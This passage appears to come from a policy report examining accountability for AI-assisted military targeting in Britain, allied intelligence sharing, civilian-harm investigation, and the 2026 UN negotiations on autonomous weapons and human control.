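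The captain would be convenient to blame because his name is on the approval and the log shows that he took 90 seconds. Finding out who decided that this was enough time, or who left X-ray lorries out of the training pictures, would take much longer. The phrase "human error", which American officials used about the strike on the school in Minab, could describe the captain's mistake or any made by these other people.

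The MOD can reduce this risk by assigning responsibility before a system enters service, as JSP 936 requires. An inquiry into the clinic strike should therefore first examine what the testers reported and what risk senior officers accepted, and then what the captain did with the information he had. Punishing him would not make future strikes safer if his approval could not have prevented the error.

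### When an ally supplies the target

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's software has recommended. Allied intelligence staff have studied the target for 16 hours, but the commander has never met them. The legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?"

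According to the article, an Australian commander must answer to Australian law, whoever built the software. The same principle applies to British commanders. Under Britain's ratification statement, they must assess the information reasonably available from all sources, so they should treat an ally's recommendation as evidence rather than an order. They may rely on it if they have good reason to trust the ally, but Britain remains responsible for the attack.

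The Cove's article suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and the source of its data. The commander would acknowledge each item before approving the strike. Data from an ally would carry a flag that required more documentation and could trigger a later review. These steps would help investigators, but if the commander still had only 90 seconds to decide, they might mainly produce better evidence against the commander. The article also proposes a second approver for riskier strikes, which would protect civilians more directly if that person had time to look at the target.

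Tollast and colleagues warn that allies may classify the same place differently. Suppose the British no-strike list includes the clinic, but an ally's system, which isn't connected to the British one, lists it as a command post. If British artillery fired at the ally's coordinates, Britain would struggle to call the mistake reasonable, because its own records were correct. If the ally fired, it would answer for its own attack, but British officers who had seen both entries would have to explain why they said nothing.

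Britain can also share responsibility when its data helps an ally carry out an unlawful strike. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules on state responsibility, a state that assists another's unlawful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if it committed the act itself. Britain would not be responsible under this test for supplying one satellite picture that an ally unexpectedly misused. If it kept sending pictures after learning that the ally used them to attack clinics, it could hardly deny that it knew the circumstances.

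Automatic sharing makes it harder to establish who knew what. The MOD wants the Digital Targeting Web to pass target data straight to an ally's weapons, so data might be sent without any British analyst considering that particular transfer. Investigators would then have to examine what the officials who set up the connection knew about the ally's conduct.

British surveillance flights over Gaza show how hard it can be for outsiders to find out how shared intelligence was used. According to *Three Years After the Gaza D Notice Britain Still Faces Questions* (2026), ministers acknowledged the flights and the sharing of intelligence with Israel. The MOD had said in 2023 that it would pass on only information relating to hostage rescue. The programme officially ended in October 2025, but the government was still refusing requests for the programme's records in July 2026. Without them, MPs cannot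 check whether British intelligence contributed to an unlawful strike, and the facts above do not prove that it did. More generally, the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights' *Avoiding civilian harm in partnered military operations* found that Britain's growing use of military partnerships risked increasing civilian harm and reducing accountability.

### The agreements with Ukraine and the United States

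Britain made two agreements in 2026 that could bring more foreign data and software into its targeting. War on the Rocks reports that on 24 August Andy Burnham, then the new prime minister, signed a partnership that made Britain the first foreign country with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. Britain can use Ukrainian battlefield data to train its military AI, and will support Ukraine with research and development in return. On 22 September Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, partly to help the two countries' forces work together.

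Ukrainian data should help British software to recognise Russian equipment, but data that is accurate in Ukraine may mislead elsewhere. Suppose Ukrainian analysts labelled thousands of pictures of pickup trucks as military because Russian assault troops were using the trucks. British software trained on those pictures might mark a farmer's pickup in Estonia as a target. The Ukrainians would have done nothing wrong, but Britain would be responsible for using the data outside Ukraine without checking it.

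War on the Rocks reports that British evaluators' access to American companies' most advanced models depends on trust and goodwill. If a company refused to explain why its model had recommended the X-ray lorry as a target, investigators might never establish whether anyone could have foreseen the error. Britain could make access to records and old versions of the software a condition of buying it, since this would be much harder to negotiate after a strike had killed people.

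### How Britain finds out about civilian deaths

An investigation can start only if somebody discovers that civilians may have died. An independent consultant's study, completed in November 2025, found that the Ministry of Defence's systems for tracking casualties, investigating them and compensating victims had fallen into disuse since the land campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan. When the ministry summarised the study in April 2026, it argued that its careful planning had kept casualties low and that its arrangements had been adequate for recent campaigns.

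The MOD's targeting policy tells staff to keep records in case of an inquiry, but does not specify who should investigate or to what standard. The investigators could be intelligence staff, lawyers, service police or operational commanders, and no formal arrangement exists to co-ordinate them. The MOD keeps data on its strikes for long periods, but has relied on particular individuals to use it well.

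Britain has accepted that it killed one civilian in ten years of bombing Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The campaign group Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, went to an information tribunal to find out how the MOD had reached that conclusion. Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’* reports that the tribunal ruled for the MOD, but found that the lack of any published procedure had "the potential to undermine public confidence". Airwars also reports that a British minister can reject an allegation of civilian harm before it is published. Ministers are accountable to Parliament for the campaign, so they have a reason to be involved, but also an interest in rejecting embarrassing allegations.

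The figure of one death could be right if British crews were exceptionally careful and lucky, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing which allegations the MOD rejected and why. The MOD will not publish the full study. Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools to track* (2026) welcomed the published summary as a step towards transparency, but argued that the gaps it revealed could put Britain in breach of its legal and political commitments. Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights' *New report calls for fresh approach to UK investigations of civilian harm* found "recurrent and systemic shortcomings" in how Britain had investigated civilian harm, including in Afghanistan and Iraq.

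The United States publishes more. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026), the Pentagon told Congress in August that three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025 had killed more than 150 civilians. It was still investigating 18 other incidents. But Human Rights Watch accused the Trump administration of stripping the military of its capacity to investigate, so an annual report does not guarantee careful investigation.

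The British study recommended a system for tracking harm and allegations, formal procedures for investigations, and greater use of public information, such as videos posted after a strike. In April 2026 officials were preparing advice for ministers on what to do next. That November, in *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) still criticised the MOD for failing to record civilian harm as it planned for more autonomy.

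A central record would be especially useful for finding software faults. If staff dismissed three allegations about X-ray lorries separately, they might not notice that the same program had recommended all three strikes. The MOD would need to link each allegation to the software version and the approval record.

British officials have also assumed that a host country would investigate deaths on its own territory, but the study found that nobody had tested this assumption. If the captain's missile had hit a clinic in Estonia, Estonian police could examine the wreckage and interview survivors, but they would need Britain to give them the software's records.

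## The attempt to write human control into a treaty

The British requirement for human involvement binds only Britain, and ministers can change it. A treaty could bind other countries too, and would be harder to abandon. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in September 2026 they agreed on the possible contents of an international instrument. In November they gave themselves two years to write one, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Britain supported both steps but still preferred to rely on existing law.

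### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Most of its rules are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. New rules on autonomous weapons could become another protocol.

The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any of them formally objects. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, calls this an effective veto for every state. The veto applies to procedure as well as substance. At the annual meeting in November 2023, Russia objected to the participation of observers. The parties had to hold the whole meeting informally and negotiate the outcome behind closed doors, according to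 Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*.

Britain favours this arrangement. Stephen Doughty, minister of state at the Foreign Office, said in a written answer on 13 November 2025 that the CCW was the right forum because it was inclusive, expert and based on consensus, which would give its conclusions the most meaningful impact (Parallel Parliament). Rules on autonomous weapons would indeed achieve more if the countries building the weapons accepted them, but those countries can also use their vetoes to keep the rules weak or delay them for years.

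The UN General Assembly offers another route because it decides by vote. A majority can start negotiations or adopt a finished text, though the Assembly cannot impose a treaty on any state. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later, with British support. The Assembly can also consider uses outside war, and its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (1 December 2025) affirms that human rights law applies to these weapons, which would matter if police forces bought them.

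During the 2023 Lords inquiry, campaigners urged Britain to take this route. Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems* argued that progress in the CCW was then impossible. The group warned that unless willing states wrote new law, countries that used autonomous weapons would set the standards through their practice.

### From guiding principles to a draft

In 2019 the CCW parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. They agreed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The principles did not define the weapons or specify how much control people need. Britain could easily accept them, since its diplomats argued that year that nobody had shown existing law to be inadequate.

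British proposals reflected the same position. In 2022 Britain suggested that the CCW's expert group write a document on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. The following year it joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles. The articles would have spelled out prohibitions that the sponsors thought the law already contained, such as a ban on weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate or control.

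In November 2023 the parties asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, which is not legally binding. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, called this "another weak mandate". UK Defence Journal reported that in an answer of 23 October 2024 Lord Coaker, minister of state at the MOD, called the mandate "strengthened" and said that Britain had joined the consensus on it.

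The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put the possible elements into a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of these weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Britain used the same adjective but applied it to human involvement, which is less demanding than control and judgement.

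In March 2026 the United States delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). It argued that existing law does not require human control and that a fixed standard could restrict legitimate weapons. The American phrase would be easier to satisfy, because a commander could judge carefully and in good faith that a munition should go into a valley even if nobody could influence what it did there. "Control" suggests that the commander's choices must continue to determine what the munition may attack.

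By then many governments wanted to stop discussing the text and start negotiating. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Reaching Critical Will, 2025). France and Germany were among them but Britain was not, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states by August 2026.

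### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The agreed elements cover the definition of the weapons, prohibitions, human control, testing and accountability.

Delegations did not settle the definition until the last day. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December draft, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the chair said before the adoption that delegations should read the final definition as based on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. So a navy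 could not exclude Phalanx merely because its designers built it to shoot down missiles.

The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which sets the limit of the definition. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they choose only a class of target and the weapon selects which objects in that class to attack, the weapon falls inside the definition. Firing Brimstone at eight tanks that a drone has found would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, while sending it to look for tanks in a valley would seem to fall inside. However, Brimstone can do both, and the chair said that the whole definition depends on what a weapon is capable of doing, so lawyers could argue that the missile is covered even in the first case.

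A week later, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, the chair said that the text requires control and human judgement to ensure that the use of a weapon complies with the law of armed conflict (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He added that the text specifies how people exercise control and judgement. Human Rights Watch (2026), commenting on the draft during the final week, listed oversight by a "responsible chain of command" as one component, so that a human can assess whether an attack would be legal.

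Türkiye recorded its understanding of these provisions before joining the consensus. It said that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also read one of them as allowing autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Other states need not share this reading, but they could not easily claim surprise if Türkiye acted on it.

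A small change in word order may also matter. The ICRC described the July draft as requiring "human judgement and control", but in September the chair and Türkiye both spoke of "control and human judgement". In the later phrase, "human" clearly describes only the judgement. The change looks like a concession to governments that would not accept "human control". It could let a state argue that software exercises some of the control, although the rest of the text, which includes a chain of command, makes that argument harder.

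The prohibitions mostly apply existing law to autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft banned the use of these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit an attack's effects as the law requires. The draft also required realistic testing and systems that identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably enough.

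Delegations weakened parts of the draft in the last week. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacture, among other things, and left the matter to possible future negotiations. He explained in the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" might have weakened existing duties. He also changed a requirement to ensure that people understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The revised text requires only that these things be understandable, because he thought understanding itself was difficult to ensure. An officer who never reads a clear manual might now meet the requirement, but would have failed the earlier version.

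Two restrictions that the ICRC wanted are missing altogether. The first, which earlier drafts included, would have limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that has learned to attack such buses may strike after the soldiers have left, whereas a tank is always a military object. The second would have banned weapons that target people directly. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of breaking the law, particularly by attacking soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

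Austria told the preparatory meeting that the result was "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. A legal commentary published by the Lieber Institute found that the report did little more than repeat existing law. That is broadly right, but repetition has some value when states disagree about what the law means. After the chair's explanation, for example, a government would find it harder to argue that a person who chooses the category "tanks" has selected each tank.

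### The agreed text and the British standard

The September text resembles British policy in several ways, partly because both let people exercise control by setting limits in advance.

| Question | September 2026 text | British standard | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | Those capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without human intervention | "Weapons which identify, select and attack targets" | The UN definition is more precise |
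| What must people do? | Exercise control and human judgement | Have context-appropriate involvement | The UN text asks more than the British sentence, but not more than JSP 936 |
| May they set limits beforehand? | Yes, at least on Türkiye's reading | Yes | About the same |
| Must lawyers review new weapons? | Yes, according to each state's obligations | Yes, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | The same for Britain |
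| May a weapon select people as targets? | No specific ban | No specific ban | The same |
| Does it cover software that only recommends targets? | Not as an autonomous weapon | Yes, under JSP 936 | Britain asks more |

The largest difference is between "involvement" in the British doctrine and "control and human judgement" in the UN text. The UN text would give an inspector better grounds to object if someone launched a munition without knowing its target profile.

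But the comparison changes if one includes JSP 936, which calls for *meaningful* human control. The UN text does not use that word. Campaigners had noticed its disappearance from the debate, and the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), listed a side event on 1 September about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Taken as a whole, British policy is at least as strict about human control as the text Britain helped to agree. It is weaker mainly because its best wording is in an internal policy that project teams can adapt.

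The UN definition could be more useful than Britain's for the Digital Targeting Web. If a drone sends coordinates straight to an artillery unit, the British wording allows the two to be treated as separate pieces of equipment. The UN drafts of December 2025 and June 2026 both referred to weapons and "functionally integrated" components (for the June draft, see Lieber Institute, *Target Selection by Machines*, 2026), which describes a linked drone and gun quite well. Gunners who load and fire the gun complicate this argument, but they are not selecting the target if they know nothing about it.

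### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW parties hold a Review Conference about every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. The expert group had recommended that the conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next.

Supporters of a treaty wanted the conference to order negotiations on a legally binding instrument. The ICRC proposed holding these negotiations in 2027. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle anything the group had failed to settle in its last week.

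Three counts of their support measure different things. In August, about 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, calling for negotiations on "an instrument". This figure is the largest partly because an instrument need not be binding.

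The opponents needed only one state to object. Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It also expected autonomous weapons to bring advantages under humanitarian law. Türkiye had said on the record that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. The United States also opposed one. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

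The conference compromised by giving the expert group two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the group had to formulate only the elements of an instrument. But the group has worked by consensus so far, and if it continues to do so, a state that rejects a treaty in 2026 will still be able to block one in 2028.

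Anews reported that the ICRC regretted the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and repeated its demand for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. Stop Killer Robots had argued in August that states already had a text from which to start negotiating, and described the conference as an "inflection point". By that measure, two more years of work on a text with no agreed legal status is disappointing. In September, campaign groups following the talks had already accused leading countries of dragging their feet, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

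Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, was more positive. She called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". She acknowledged that the secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted governments to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and she urged them to make the new instrument as strong as possible.

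Nakamitsu and the ICRC were describing the same compromise and differed mostly over timing. Two years of drafting may be justified to keep Russia, China and the United States in the negotiations if armies change slowly, but forces are already using weapons that choose their own targets, and by 2028 they will have bought and trained with many more. A government that has just spent billions on a weapon is less likely to agree to ban it. The delay therefore favours the states that want few restrictions, even if all the negotiators work in good faith.

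### Whether Britain changed its position

Britain's votes in the UN General Assembly do not clearly show whether it wants a treaty. It voted for the first resolution on the subject in December 2023, and apparently for those of 2024 and 2025. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' opinions and the 2024 one set up consultations, so a government could support both without wanting new law. It is unclear whether Britain was among the 163 states that backed the stronger call of October 2026.

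On 19 April 2024 the Earl of Minto, then minister of state at the MOD, told the Lords that the government did not support a swift agreement on an effective international instrument. "That would be a gift to our adversaries," he said, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons*. He feared that countries that ignored international law would use a definition to hold back those that obeyed it.

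After the change of government in July 2024, British diplomats were friendlier about the process but made no promise about its result. On 3 September 2026 the British delegate called the revised text clearer and more concise, and stressed that it had to be "legally and operationally sound". At the preparatory meeting a week later, Britain "warmly" welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support". Unlike Austria, it did not call for negotiations on a protocol at that meeting.

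In November Britain joined the consensus on the two-year mandate. Luke Pollard, minister for defence readiness and industry, explained the decision in a parliamentary answer, which UA.News relayed from UK Defence Journal on 3 December. The group would consider how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, what measures would put it into practice, and whether states need to codify or develop the law. It would then recommend a legal form, possibly a binding protocol. Pollard also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the risk to British personnel and help them operate where an enemy contests their access. He said Britain would use the weapons responsibly, with "context-appropriate human involvement".

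Pollard's answer differs in tone from Minto's speech. A government that thinks any effective instrument would benefit its enemies would not normally agree to help write one, and Britain has now accepted that the result might be binding. But Pollard did not say that Britain wanted a binding protocol, or that existing law was inadequate. The three questions he listed leave Britain free to answer that the law already applies, that governments should share good practice, and that nothing new needs to be developed. That outcome would closely resemble the document Britain proposed in 2022.

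The events of 2023 and 2024 also suggest caution. Britain joined the consensus on the earlier mandate, which left the nature of the instrument open, and five months later Minto told peers that the government did not support one. Joining a consensus in the CCW shows that a government accepts a process, but it is weak evidence of what the government wants the process to produce. In this case, it probably kept the British position open rather than changing it. Britain would give a clearer sign if it said which of the September elements it would accept as law.

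### What a binding protocol would change

A new protocol would bind Britain only if Britain ratified it. The government would first have to lay the text before Parliament, and could attach statements of interpretation, as it did with Additional Protocol I. It might, for instance, declare that setting operational parameters is a form of human control.

After ratification, ministers could no longer remove the requirement by publishing a new policy paper, and would have to withdraw from the protocol instead. Under the CCW's rules, a withdrawal takes effect after a year, and a state that is then fighting a war remains bound until the war ends. This would have mattered in May 2026, when Al Carns wanted the ability to take people out of the loop "when required". Ministers are most likely to want an exception under the pressure of a war, and a protocol would prevent them from making any it did not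 allow.

If a protocol were adopted, lawyers carrying out Article 36 reviews before a weapon enters service would also have to check it against the new rules. Parliament might need to pass an Act to make breaches a crime, as it did in 1998 for anti-personnel mines and in 2010 for cluster munitions.

The protocol's effect on combat would depend on its terms. If it copied the September text, British forces could probably keep using Phalanx at sea and Brimstone against tanks in a narrow area, because people would have set the limits. They would find it harder to justify a munition with no boundary or time limit.

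The ICRC's two additions would have a greater effect. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would stop British forces from letting a drone find and attack infantry by itself, as Ukraine's Saker Scout can. Limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would still permit attacks on tanks and missile launchers, but not on pickup trucks that soldiers are temporarily using. A person could still choose to attack those trucks. Neither change would require human approval for every strike.

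A non-binding text would leave most of this to the government's discretion. Britain could depart from it without breaking the law, no court could enforce it, and ministers could still remove a requirement from British policy. But it could be useful, because military lawyers could cite it in weapons reviews, MPs could ask why a new drone did not meet it, and allies could use it to compare their procedures before sharing targets. The 2022 policy already works in much the same way, though, so British forces might notice little difference.

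Minto's concern about adversaries applies mainly to a binding protocol. If Russia refused to join one, British forces would have to follow rules that Russian forces did not. Britain accepted this when it joined the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which Russia has never joined. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the mine ban because they fear a Russian attack, so a treaty that binds only one side can lose members when they feel threatened. A protocol close to the September text would carry less of this risk, because Britain already accepts most of what it would require.

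Neither kind of instrument would necessarily cover software that recommends targets to a person. The captain in the earlier examples approves the target, so the artillery he orders to fire is not an autonomous weapon under the September definition. The negotiators could complete a strong protocol by 2028 without changing anything about his decision.
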